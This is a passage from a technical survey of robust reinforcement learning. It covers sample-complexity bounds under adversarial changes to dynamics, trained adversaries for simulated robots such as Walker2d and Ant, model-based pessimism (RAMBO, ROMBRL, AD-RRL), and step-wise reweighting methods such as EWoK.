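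With $p=0.9$, $q=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the best policy has a worst-case return of 2.58, and a policy that picks the wrong action in the bad state has 2.50. An algorithm can do no better than guess that action, so it loses an average of 0.04 per episode in at least one version, even though it earns the maximum of 3 points in every training episode.

The usual measure of this cost is regret, the total shortfall over $K$ episodes:

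$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^\star(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\right].$$

Here $V^{\pi_k}$ is the worst-case value of the policy used in episode $k$, and $V^\star$ is the best worst-case value that any policy achieves. If an algorithm learns successfully, regret grows more slowly than $K$ and the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes and prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least order $\sigma HK$ in one of the two versions, so its average shortfall there does not shrink towards zero. They call the cause the curse of support shift.

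If the agent could start in the bad state, trying each action twenty times would nearly always identify the better one. But no sequence of actions in the ordinary environment leads to that state, so better exploration can't help.

### When the missing states do not matter

Lu and colleagues recover efficient learning by assuming that rewards are never negative and that the lowest optimal worst-case value of any state is zero. They call this the vanishing minimal value assumption. It holds, for example, if there are fail states, which give no reward and which the agent can never leave. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives a robot that falls and cannot get up as a natural example.

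The assumption works because an adversary that wants to do as much harm as possible moves probability to a state worth zero, and the learner already knows what that state contributes to the average. For a total-variation limit $\sigma$, Lu and colleagues prove that

$$\min_{\tilde P:\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde P,P)\le\sigma}\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[V]=(1-\sigma)\min_{\tilde P:\,\tilde P/P\le 1/(1-\sigma)}\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[V].$$

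The minimum on the right is taken only over reweightings of the ordinary next states, with no weight above $1/(1-\sigma)$. It equals the CVaR of the next state's value, which is the average over the worst fraction $1-\sigma$ of cases. In the walking example, if a lurch is worth 0 instead of 3, the worst 80 per cent of ordinary landings have an average value of 9.44. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 7.55, which is the correct worst-case value even though the data contain no lurches.

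Their algorithm estimates the ordinary dynamics from counts, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and plans against the worst case. Its regret grows only with the square root of $K$, ignoring logarithms. To find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\Delta$ of the best, it needs a number of episodes of order

$$\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\Delta^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. A stronger adversary reduces this number. If it can send the agent to a worthless state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, events more than about $1/\sigma$ steps ahead hardly affect the value.

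Walker2D nearly satisfies the assumption, because an episode normally ends when the robot falls, after which rewards are zero. But a robot that slides backwards at more than one metre per second gets a negative reward, so some states may be worth less than a fall. Replacing negative rewards with zero would solve this. The assumption is much less suitable for a robot that is supposed to get up again, since its return depends on what it does on the floor.

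It also does not carry over to KL budgets. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with fail states and a total-variation limit, the worst-case dynamics never raise the probability of moving to any state other than a fail state. A KL adversary can raise it. In the earlier example with $\eta=0.5$, the adversary raised the probability of a stumble from 0.09 to 0.315, although a stumble is not a fail state and the walker needs to know how to recover from it.

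### The supremal visitation ratio

He and colleagues measure how much more often the worst case visits a state than ordinary training does. Let $d_h^\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in the ordinary environment, and let $q_h^\pi(s)$ be the same probability under the worst dynamics for that policy. The supremal visitation ratio is

$$C_{\mathrm{vr}}=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q_h^\pi(s)}{d_h^\pi(s)}.$$

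This is the largest importance weight that any state can have, at any step and under any policy. It is 1 without an adversary and infinite if the adversary can reach a state that ordinary training never visits.

Small changes in probability at each step can produce a very large ratio over an episode. Suppose the walker reaches a posture only after five stumbles in a row, and stumbles are independent and equally likely at every step within an episode. It reaches the posture in about 6 per million ordinary episodes and 3 per thousand worst-case episodes, a ratio of about 525.

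He et al. prove that any algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{vr}}K}$ on some problem, and that the regret of their algorithm, ORBIT, depends on $C_{\mathrm{vr}}$ and $K$ in the same way. For a total-variation limit, ORBIT needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{vr}}S^3AH^4/\Delta^2$ episodes, so training time grows in proportion to the ratio $C_{\mathrm{vr}}$. The upper and lower bounds depend differently on the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length, and the KL version also requires a lower limit on every non-zero transition probability.

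When nothing limits the ratio, learning can become exponentially hard. He et al. construct problems with $A$ actions in which $C_{\mathrm{vr}}=2^{2A}$, about a trillion for 20 actions, and the regret is at least of order $2^A\sqrt K$. In the worst case, the agent often visits a critical state that it almost never reaches in ordinary training. In a milder test with six states and ten actions, they raised the ratio by making some states harder to reach, and the learned policy fell further short of the best one.

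Ghosh, Atia and Wang report in *ORVIT* (2026) efficient learning for $\chi^2$ and KL budgets without limiting this ratio. Their KL bound on the number of samples contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which exceeds $10^{86}$ for ten-step episodes, so it is consistent with exponential hardness. Their $\chi^2$ regret bound, of order $\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}$ where $\sigma$ is now the $\chi^2$ budget, has no such factor and cannot hold in general.

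In one counterexample, a walker stumbles with probability 1/4 at each step, and if it doesn't stumble, it is safe for the rest of the episode. After 40 stumbles in a row, it reaches a critical state with the same two unknown actions as in Lu and colleagues' problem. A $\chi^2$ budget of 3 lets the adversary make every stumble certain, so the walker always reaches the critical state in the worst case, but only about once in $10^{24}$ episodes of ordinary training. After $10^{20}$ episodes, the algorithm almost certainly has no data on either action, and its average regret is about 0.19 in at least one version of the problem. The bound would give about 0.000003, ignoring constants and logarithms.

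### Three kinds of access to data

All these difficulties concern a learner that can only run episodes in the ordinary environment. Other learners have a fixed dataset, or a simulator that they can query at any state and action, called a generative model. Ordinary simulators usually let the agent choose only its actions, but a physics simulator can often act as a generative model if researchers set the joint positions and speeds before each step.

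A fixed dataset can solve Lu and colleagues' problem if it includes the bad state, perhaps because somebody placed the robot there. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires only robust partial coverage, meaning the data must cover what the best robust policy would encounter anywhere in the uncertainty set, but need not cover every policy. However, the learner can't collect more data to fill a gap, and a large log of ordinary walking may have the same gap as a small one.

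*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies one-step decisions in which the adversary may change how often each state, or context, arises. The data must then include every possible context, but they need to cover only the actions that the best robust policy would take.

A generative model also lets the learner choose the states. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with such a model, robust learning under a total-variation limit on changes to the transition probabilities never takes more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Under the same type of limit, learning by interaction is impossible in general.

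The table compares results for total-variation limits. The simulator result is measured in single transitions and uses $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon, while the interaction results are measured in episodes. The formulas therefore indicate how the requirements grow but are not directly comparable.

| Access | Extra condition | Order of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator queried at any state and action | None | $\min\{H,1/\sigma\}H^2SA/\Delta^2$ |
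| Fixed dataset | Finite coverage coefficient $C$ | $C\,H^4S^2A/\Delta^2$ |
| Interaction | None | No amount is enough in general |
| Interaction | Vanishing minimal value | $\min\{H,1/\sigma\}H^2SA/\Delta^2$ |
| Interaction | Finite $C_{\mathrm{vr}}$ | $C_{\mathrm{vr}}H^4S^3A/\Delta^2$ |

For KL budgets, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, query every state and action $N$ times. They estimate the ordinary dynamics from the frequencies of the next states, then solve the worst-case problem using the one-temperature dual. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest non-zero transition probability. For a budget $\epsilon$ between 1 and $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the total number of samples is of order

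$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{p_{\min}}+\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms. The factor outside the brackets is the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning. With a discount of 0.99, a smallest probability of 0.01 and a budget of 1.67, the expression in brackets is about 630. That is expensive, but it contains no visitation ratio and does not grow exponentially with the horizon. Rare events still matter, since each query may have to be repeated many times before a lurch occurs. But the learner can query the posture that follows five stumbles directly, whereas ordinary interaction would take about 170,000 episodes to reach it once.

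Learning takes far fewer samples when the adversary's budget is very small or very large. When the budget is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, Wang, Bastian and colleagues need the same order of samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. When it is at least $\log(1/p_{\min})$, which is 4.61 in the three-state walking example, the adversary can put all its probability on the worst next state. Learning then requires only finding out which next states are possible, which takes on the order of $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, whatever the desired accuracy.

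For budgets between these extremes, they also prove lower bounds that grow with the budget and with $1/p_{\min}$. Rare next states therefore increase the number of samples needed even with access to a generative model.

### What the adversary must control

Adversarial rollouts can avoid the support condition only if the adversary can change the environment's transitions or starting states. In Lu and colleagues' problem, an adversary that only chose the agent's actions would never leave the good state, because no action leads out of it. To reach the bad state, it would need to change the transition itself, for example by pushing the robot over, or start some episodes there.

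Controlling the agent's actions is enough to collect the missing experience when designers expect only those actions to be disturbed. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) study an adversary that, with some fixed probability, replaces the agent's chosen action. Their algorithm achieves the best possible order of regret through interaction alone. Ordinary interaction can supply the needed data because the agent could reach any state the adversary can by choosing the same actions.

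To change the dynamics, an adversary needs either physical means, such as a machine that pushes the robot, or a simulator that computes the push correctly. A model learned from ordinary data is not enough. In Lu and colleagues' problem, such a model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about which action is better in the bad state. An adversary could use the model to put the agent in that state repeatedly, but the agent might learn the wrong way to get out.

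## Rollouts generated by a trained adversary

Researchers can use a physics simulator to train an adversary that takes the agent to states missing from ordinary data. The agent can then learn from the episodes that follow, which need no importance weights.

### Why the weights disappear

Suppose the adversary sees the state $s$ and applies a force $b$ with probability $\nu(b\mid s)$. As long as $\nu$ stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary environment with the kernel

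$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The pushes are now part of the physics, like gusts of wind. The rollouts come from $P_\nu$, and the return being estimated is also the agent's return in $P_\nu$, so every factor of the importance weight cancels and the weight is 1 at any horizon. PPO still uses its one-step ratios, but these stay close to 1.

The remaining variance is that of the returns under attack. If an adversary produced the tilted probabilities from the walking example (0.259, 0.315 and 0.426), 1,000 landings would estimate the value of 4.16 with a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.56 for 1,000 reweighted ordinary landings. For ten landings in a row, 1,000 attacked trajectories would estimate the expected total of 41.6 with a standard error of 0.4. It would take about seven trillion reweighted ordinary trajectories to match a single attacked one.

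False observations complicate this, because the agent no longer knows the true state. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training the agent on the true state gave worse results than training it on the false observations. They also prove that a fixed observation adversary leaves the agent with a partially observable problem, so its best response may depend on earlier observations. In a small grid world, an adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell kept steering a memoryless agent into a trap. A policy with eight memory states almost always avoided it. Without adversarial training, however, memory does not protect the agent. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary PPO agent's worst return was −886 with memory and −660 without it.

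### How the two learners take turns

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for many later methods. Its method, RARL, lets the adversary apply forces at points the designers choose. Training alternates between two phases and collects separate rollouts in each. The agent first trains against a fixed adversary for a number of updates, and then the adversary learns to disrupt a fixed agent.

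A trained adversary can find attacks that are not obvious. When a cart is moving fast while balancing a pole, the RARL adversary pushes in the direction of motion, so the pole falls unless the cart speeds up further. Pushing against the motion might seem the best way to topple the pole, but the cart can respond to that by slowing down.

Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way to sample the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, with the size of the adversary's force replacing $\alpha$. This is only an analogy, because the force can create episodes that would never occur in ordinary training, while sampling the worst fraction only selects from those that do.

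SA-ATLA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, applies the same scheme to observations. The adversary adds an offset to each coordinate of the true state, and the algorithm clips the result to the permitted budget. In each round, the agent gets one batch of rollouts and one update, then the adversary gets the same. The adversary therefore uses about half of all environment steps, but it learns attacks that take several steps to do their damage. The earlier Robust Sarsa attack reduced an ordinary HalfCheetah agent's return to 489, whereas the learned adversary made the agent run backwards, for a return of −660. An agent trained only against Robust Sarsa might never experience running backwards.

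Learning the offsets is harder for robots with many sensors. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 111 state inputs in these tests but only eight joint torques. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference by splitting the adversary in two. A learned "director" proposes harmful torques, and an "actor", which does not learn, searches for a permitted false observation that brings the agent's torques as close as possible to the proposal. The director therefore has to explore only eight dimensions. For finite problems, the best director produces the best possible attack if the actor's search is exact. The actor needs full access to the agent's network, which is easy to provide during training.

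PA-ATLA alternates between training this adversary and training the agent. Sun and colleagues report that it needs fewer training steps than SA-ATLA. The table compares the three adversaries on Walker2d.

| Method | What the adversary sees | What it outputs | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | The state | Four numbers: a two-dimensional force on each foot | Minus the agent's reward |
| SA-ATLA | The true state | 17 offsets to the observation | Minus the agent's reward |
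| PA-ATLA | The true state and the agent's network | Six target torques, which the actor turns into a false observation | Minus the agent's reward |

### Bias from a weak adversary

The return under any permitted adversary $\nu$ is at least as high as the return under the best one:

$$J(\pi,\nu)\;\ge\;\min_{\nu'}J(\pi,\nu').$$

An imperfect adversary therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Suppose the designers allow a KL budget of 1.67, but the adversary has learned only the milder attack with $\eta=0.25$. A thousand landings then give an estimate of 7.91 with a standard error of 0.10, although the true worst-case return is 4.16. More rollouts would shrink the standard error but not the bias, whereas a consistent weighted estimator would converge to 4.16.

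The same bias affects training. Lurches make up 9 per cent of this adversary's landings instead of 43 per cent, so the agent gets much less practice with the outcome that matters most.

Sun and colleagues measured how large the bias can be by testing each agent against two types of learned attacker with the same budget. SA-ATLA trains against SA-RL, and PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD. Their SA-ATLA agent also had memory and an SA-Reg penalty.

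| Agent | Ant, SA-RL attack | Ant, PA-AD attack | Hopper, SA-RL attack | Hopper, PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-ATLA | 3,765 | 220 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,694 | 2,986 | 1,529 | 2,521 |

On Ant, testing the SA-ATLA agent with the SA-RL attack overstated its worst-case return by more than 3,500 points. On Hopper, each agent did better against the type of attacker it had met in training, which suggests that agents specialise. A stronger training adversary is still worth having, because on Ant PA-ATLA did only slightly worse than SA-ATLA under SA-RL and much better under PA-AD.

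The penalty also accounts for much of the SA-ATLA agent's score of 3,765. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Ant, adversarial rollouts alone gave a worst return of 33, and adding memory raised it to 716. The SA-Reg penalty without adversarial rollouts gave 2,511. One plausible reason the rollouts helped less is that the training adversary stayed weak, because good offsets for 111 inputs are hard to learn.

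A sensible check is to freeze the finished agent and train new adversaries against it, using several methods and many settings, because Andam and colleagues found that the most damaging settings differ between agents. The agent's lowest return against these adversaries is a tighter upper bound on its worst-case return.

### Instability and forgotten attacks

Two learners that adjust to each other may never settle on a good solution, even with perfect gradients. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, give an example in which a single number $\theta$ describes the agent, another number $\omega$ describes the adversary, and the return is

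$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega.$$

The agent tries to raise the return and the adversary tries to lower it. At the equilibrium, $\theta=\omega=0$, neither can gain by changing only its own parameter. But if both parameters start at 1 and are updated with very small gradient steps, they stop at about $\theta=1.37$ and $\omega=0.37$, with a return of −0.25. Both gradients are zero there, but with $\omega$ fixed, the agent's return is at its minimum, so any change in $\theta$ would raise it. If both parameters start at 0.1, they circle the equilibrium forever, because these steps keep $\theta^2+\omega^2$ constant.

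Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to the agent's and the adversary's updates and average the results. In effect, they look for a distribution over agents and adversaries instead of a single pair. The noise helps the learners escape points where both gradients are zero. On simulated robots, the resulting policies performed better under changed test conditions than those from standard gradient methods.

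Circling can also make an agent forget. Suppose the adversary pushes the walker left until the walker learns to brace against it, then switches to pushing right. New batches no longer contain pushes to the left, and an on-policy learner discards its old batches, so the walker may lose the earlier skill. The adversary can then gain by switching back. Designers can keep copies of old adversaries and bring them back from time to time. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) describes a related approach that trains the agent against a whole population of adversaries. Both approaches require more rollouts.

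### Adversaries inside learned models

If no simulator is available, the adversary can work inside a model learned from data. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, make the model itself the adversary. Their agent has a fixed dataset $D$ and cannot collect more. They first fit a set of neural networks that predict the next state and reward, then alternate between improving the policy in this model and changing the model to minimise

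$$\lambda V^\pi-\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\log\hat P(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

The first term lowers the policy's value, and the second keeps the model's predictions close to the recorded transitions. Where the dataset has no transitions, only the first term applies directly, so the model can become pessimistic.

The gradient of the first term resembles a policy gradient in which the model's "action" is the next state and reward. After each simulated step, RAMBO compares $r+\gamma V(s')$ with the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$. The update makes outcomes that are worse than expected more likely and better ones less likely. In the walking example, the expected value is 9.45, so a clean landing worth 10 loses a little probability and a lurch worth 0 gains a lot.

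The simulated rollouts last only two or five steps and start from recorded states, which limits how much prediction errors accumulate. The agent trains on a mixture of simulated and recorded transitions.

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on 12 datasets from simulated robots, using a scale on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Its total score was 826.2, compared with 694.4 without the adversarial updates. On six datasets of an Ant robot in mazes, the total was 67.0 with the updates and 45.8 without them. These comparisons favour RAMBO, because its score on each dataset is the best from three settings, one of which has no adversarial updates. When a rule chose the settings without testing policies in the real environment, RAMBO's total on the 12 datasets was 785.5, still well above 694.4, but its total on the mazes fell to 37.8, below the version without an adversary.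 The evidence for adversarial updates is therefore good on the 12 datasets and weak on the mazes.

These tests show that pessimism protects a policy from errors in its model. None of them changed the environment after training, so they don't show whether pessimism also protects against changes such as a slippery floor.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, did add disturbances at test time. They argue that RAMBO's alternating updates are unstable and overcautious, and that its older simulated rollouts go out of date as the model changes. Their method, ROMBRL, treats the policy as a leader that anticipates how the worst model will respond. With policy parameters $\theta$ and model parameters $\phi$, a simple version of the policy update follows

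$$\nabla_\theta J-(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L)^{\top}(\nabla^2_{\phi}\mathcal L)^{-1}\nabla_\phi J,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the return $J$ plus a multiplier times the amount by which the model exceeds its KL limit. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second estimates how a change in the policy would shift the worst model, and how that shift would affect the return. The full version also takes account of changes in the multiplier.

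In theory, the full correction is zero when the model is the worst one within a fixed limit, because small adjustments along the limit then leave the return unchanged to first order. The correction can therefore help only while the model lags behind the policy, which is probably most of the time. On one Walker2d dataset, alternating updates gave the lowest return, the simple correction raised it a little, and the full correction raised it much more.

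With random noise equal to 5 per cent of each change in state, ROMBRL averaged 77.7 over the 12 robot datasets and RAMBO averaged 55.8. Two Walker2d datasets account for about 60 per cent of the gap. On the nine datasets for which Chen and colleagues also give noise-free results, noise lowered RAMBO's average from 82.7 to 66.0, while ROMBRL's barely changed, from 92.8 to 93.4. Random noise is a much gentler test than a trained adversary, so these scores are weak evidence of how either method performs in the worst case.

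A different approach is to generate whole trajectories at once. A diffusion model starts with random numbers and removes noise in many small steps until a realistic trajectory remains. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, steer this process towards low returns. Their method, AD-RRL, trains a second network to predict the return of a partly denoised trajectory. If $g_i$ is the gradient of this prediction at step $i$, and the model would normally sample with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, AD-RRL moves the mean to

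$$\mu_i-c_i\Sigma_i g_i,\qquad c_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{N\,g_i^{\top}\Sigma_i g_i}},$$

where $N$ is the number of denoising steps. This approximates exponential tilting of whole trajectories.

Foffano and colleagues choose $c_i$ to keep every trajectory's weight below $1/\alpha$, as CVaR requires, but their formula does not guarantee this because the ratio between a normal density and a shifted copy has no upper limit. Along the sequence of denoising steps, half of the weights exceed $1/\alpha$. The formula instead fixes the average logarithm of the weights at $\log(1/\alpha)$, so it acts as a KL budget, equal to 3.0 nats for $\alpha=0.05$. The true worst 5 per cent of episodes have the same divergence from the ordinary distribution.

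In each iteration of AD-RRL, the current policy collects data in the real environment, the networks learn from these data, and the policy trains on steered trajectories that start from recorded states. The adversary needs no environment steps of its own. After 1.5 million steps, AD-RRL had a return of 4,358 on Walker2d under normal physics, against 3,489 for PolyGRAD, a similar diffusion method without the steering. On Hopper, its return was slightly lower, at 3,280 against 3,347.

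AD-RRL also did better than the other methods in most tests with altered mass, friction or gravity. Its performance fell under some extreme changes, and Foffano and colleagues suggest that the model rarely generates the relevant trajectories because they are implausible under the training physics. The max-min method M2TD3 had a return of only 362 on Hopper under normal physics. It had evidently failed to learn the task, so beating it on Hopper is not evidence of robustness.

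### Model errors that look like hard cases

An adversary inside a learned model looks for low returns, and it can get them from the model's errors as easily as from real dangers. Suppose the real walker never lurches from a certain posture and lands cleanly with probability 0.91, but the model wrongly assigns 0.01 of that probability to a lurch. An adversary with a budget of 1.67 would make the agent lurch on 43 per cent of its landings. The estimated worst-case value would be 4.16, when the correct value for that budget is about 5.71. The agent might then give up a faster gait to avoid an event that cannot happen.

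The error would hardly affect ordinary training in the same model, since it would occur in only one landing in a hundred. Selecting for low returns makes errors that underestimate returns more common in the training data and hides errors that overestimate them. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous posture is safe, the adversary gets no reward for producing that posture.

Some of this pessimism is deliberate. An agent with a fixed dataset cannot collect more data, so it makes sense to avoid states that the dataset barely covers. Rigter and colleagues also rely on a guarantee that, if the true environment is in the permitted set, the policy's value under the worst model in the set is a lower bound on its real value. The guarantee requires the exact worst model, but gradient updates only approximate it. The resulting estimate of the worst-case value is too high, so it may not be a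 lower bound.

Short rollouts from recorded states reduce model error because mistakes have fewer steps to accumulate. Generating a trajectory all at once avoids feeding each prediction into the next, but the trajectory can still be physically impossible. If researchers have a trusted simulator, they can replay the model's hard cases in it, using the same starting states and actions, and drop those that do not recur. Without one, they may be unable to tell a rare danger from a model error.

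### Does worst-case training make policies timid?

A common objection to training on adversarial rollouts is that the agent prepares for rare disasters and performs worse the rest of the time, and there is some evidence for this. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, plain SA-ATLA doubled the worst return on Walker2d but lowered the return without an attack from 4,472 to 3,138. In the scores Zouitine and colleagues list for many combinations of mass and friction, RARL's average return was lower than an ordinary agent's on most tasks, and its worst-case return over all the tasks was no better.

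Some adversarially trained agents avoid this loss. In the original experiments, RARL agents had higher returns than ordinary agents on four robots without disturbances, averaged over 50 training runs each. AD-RRL also did better on most robots under normal physics. Adversarial rollouts may help in these cases because they give the agent more varied experience. Memory can also recover part of the loss. It raised SA-ATLA's return on Walker2d without attacks to 3,920.

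Limiting the adversary's strength is the most direct remedy. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. With no force, RARL reduces to ordinary training. RAMBO's $\lambda$ similarly controls the adversary's strength, and on some datasets the best value was zero.

Designers can also mix attacked episodes with ordinary ones. If a fraction $m$ of episodes includes the adversary, the agent maximises $(1-m)J_{\text{ordinary}}+mJ_{\text{attacked}}$. Suppose a cautious gait earns 1,500 points normally and 1,400 under attack, while a fast gait earns 2,000 and 600. Pure worst-case training favours the cautious gait. With $m=0.2$, the fast gait scores 1,720 and the cautious gait 1,480; the cautious gait scores higher only when $m$ exceeds about 0.38. Mixing therefore makes the agent less cautious by reducing the weight on the worst case, unless importance weights set the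 objective independently of the mix of episodes in the data.

IWOCS, the method that Zouitine and colleagues propose, restricts the adversary to one set of physical conditions per episode. It avoids training two learners against each other:

1. Train an ordinary agent in one fixed environment and keep its critic.
2. For each state and action, take the lowest value that any critic trained so far predicts, and choose the action for which this lowest value is highest.
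3. Search the permitted environments for the one in which the resulting policy does worst.
4. Add that environment to the list, train a new agent in it, and repeat until the search finds nothing worse than the critics predict.

Each agent learns in a fixed environment, and the growing list prevents the method from forgetting earlier worst cases. The version for robots uses an evolutionary search over two or three physical parameters, such as mass and friction. In each state, it follows the trained policy whose critic gives the lowest value. If the state is unfamiliar to all the trained policies, it falls back on a policy trained under randomly chosen physics.

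The critics can overestimate the agent's return, because each predicts the return of an agent that acts perfectly for one known environment. Suppose the walker must shorten its stride on ice and lengthen it on a sticky floor, and cannot tell in advance which floor it is on. Each critic predicts success at the start of the episode, but no single memoryless policy succeeds on both floors. The search then keeps returning a floor already on the list, and the method stops early. In a test with a humanoid robot, four of ten runs stopped after the first round without improving the worst return, while the other six raised it by 21 to 32 per cent.

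Zouitine and colleagues normalized worst-case return so that an ordinary agent scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. IWOCS averaged 1.88 over 11 tasks, compared with 0.70 for training under random physics and about 0 for RARL. Most of its lead over M2TD3 comes from two Hopper tasks, where it scored 6.34 and 4.64. Without them, its average is 1.08. It did poorly on Ant, where it scored −0.27 and 0.43. The training budgets were equal at four or five million steps, but the search for worst-case environments took additional episodes.

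The results for average performance are stronger evidence against the objection about timidity. Over the whole range of masses and frictions, IWOCS had a higher average return than both M2TD3 and training under random physics on all nine tasks other than Ant. Part of this advantage may come from the fallback policy, which was trained for average performance and takes over in unfamiliar states. Using several specialised policies may also help, because no single network has to find a cautious compromise for every mass and friction.

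## Weighting one step at a time

Weights for whole trajectories vary too much to be useful, and a trained adversary needs rollouts of its own and may still be weak. Several methods avoid both problems by correcting each step separately, so weights never multiply along a trajectory.

Under rectangularity, the worst-case value of the next state already accounts for everything that happens later, including attacks, so the learner needs only the weight for the current step.

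Suppose the walker makes ten landings against the adversary with $\eta=0.5$, and each landing gets only its own weight. A thousand ordinary trajectories then estimate the expected total of 41.6 with a standard error of about 1.8, whereas whole-trajectory weights would require trillions of trajectories. Separate weights are enough here because one landing does not affect the next. A real lurch changes the rest of the episode, so the learner must continue the simulation from the lurch, estimate the lurch's value with a critic, or estimate how often the worst case would lead to each state.

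### Choosing among several next states

Wang and colleagues continue the simulation. Their method, EWoK (from "estimated worst kernel"), turns the tilting weights into selection probabilities:

1. The agent chooses an action in the current state.
2. The simulator draws $N$ possible next states for that state and action.
3. A critic estimates the value $v$ of each one, and the algorithm picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{-v/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the temperature, $1/\eta$.
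4. The agent moves to the chosen state, and the transition joins the training data with a weight of 1.
5. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy and the critic on these data.

Lurches become more common in the data, and the agent also experiences what follows them, so it gets more practice at recovering. The method requires no second learner, but the simulator must be able to repeat a step from exactly the same state, which a physical robot cannot do.

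The critic needs to predict values under the worst dynamics, which depend on its predictions. Wang and colleagues prove that repeated tilting converges, with each round multiplying the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The theorem assumes a fixed policy, exact values in every round, and the right temperature for each state and action, but the practical algorithm has a changing policy, a learned critic, and one temperature for all states. In the larger experiments, the store of past transitions holds a million steps, the length of the whole training run, so transitions that an untrained critic selected at the start stay in the data until the end.

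### What ten draws can miss

The theorem also assumes that next states come from the exact tilted distribution, but EWoK can choose only among the $N$ states it has drawn. In the three-state example, it should choose a lurch 43 per cent of the time, but a batch of ten draws contains one only 9.6 per cent of the time. A batch of 100 contains one 63 per cent of the time.

| Draws per step | Batch contains a lurch | Algorithm chooses a lurch | Expected value |
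|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 9.45 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 7.31 |
| 100 | 63% | 33% | 4.92 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 42% | 4.23 |
| No limit | 100% | 43% | 4.16 |

With ten draws, the simulated adversary is about as harmful as an exact one with $\eta=0.3$, which corresponds to a KL budget of 0.39 instead of 1.67. Longer training does not remove this bias, because it depends on the number of draws at each step. The expected values in the table are also the average results of the weighted estimator with the same number of samples, so EWoK has the same bias towards ordinary conditions as that estimator.

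Much of the shortfall arises because, with $N$ draws, EWoK can make a next state at most $N$ times as likely as it is in ordinary training. The exact weight on a lurch is 42.6, so even 42 draws could not reproduce it.

Wang and colleagues used 10 or 15 draws. In their tests of different numbers, very few draws improved little on ordinary training, but adding more did not always help. Their randomness came from Gaussian noise, which spreads the next states over a continuous range. Ten draws probably represent such a range much better than a rare disaster.

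### EWoK on Cartpole and the walker

In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Wang and colleagues added small random shifts to the cart's position and trained agents with PPO and with Double DQN (an off-policy method for tasks with a few discrete actions). They then tested the agents after changing the noise, gravity, masses or pole length. As conditions moved away from those in training, agents trained with EWoK kept more of their reward than agents trained the ordinary way. They also did better than agents trained with domain randomisation, which varies conditions randomly during training. Each randomised agent had trained on variations of the parameter that the test changed, whereas the EWoK agents had trained only once, under normal physics.

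The larger experiments used three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which a two-legged robot has to stand, walk or run. The base algorithms were soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, both off-policy. Training added zero-mean random noise to the robot's actions, and the tests shifted the mean by up to 0.3 in either direction. EWoK lost less performance than ordinary training in all three tasks. It also generally did better when the joints became stiffer or the limbs changed length. On the running task it got less reward than ordinary training under normal conditions, and lowering $\kappa$ too far made policies overcautious.

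With SAC, drawing ten next states lengthened training only from about five hours to six, because simulating a step took much less time than updating the networks. The results show that mild, simulated pessimism helps against changes the agent did not encounter in training. They provide little evidence about the worst case, since the tests applied fixed changes one at a time and included no trained attacker. Wang and colleagues also did not compare EWoK with adversarial training.

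### Putting the tilt into the critic's targets

Kim and Sreenath leave the rollouts alone and apply the tilt when they train the critic. In their method, RAPO, PPO first collects a batch under ordinary conditions. For each recorded state and action, a set of simulators with different physical parameters then supplies $m$ possible next states, and the critic learns to predict the target

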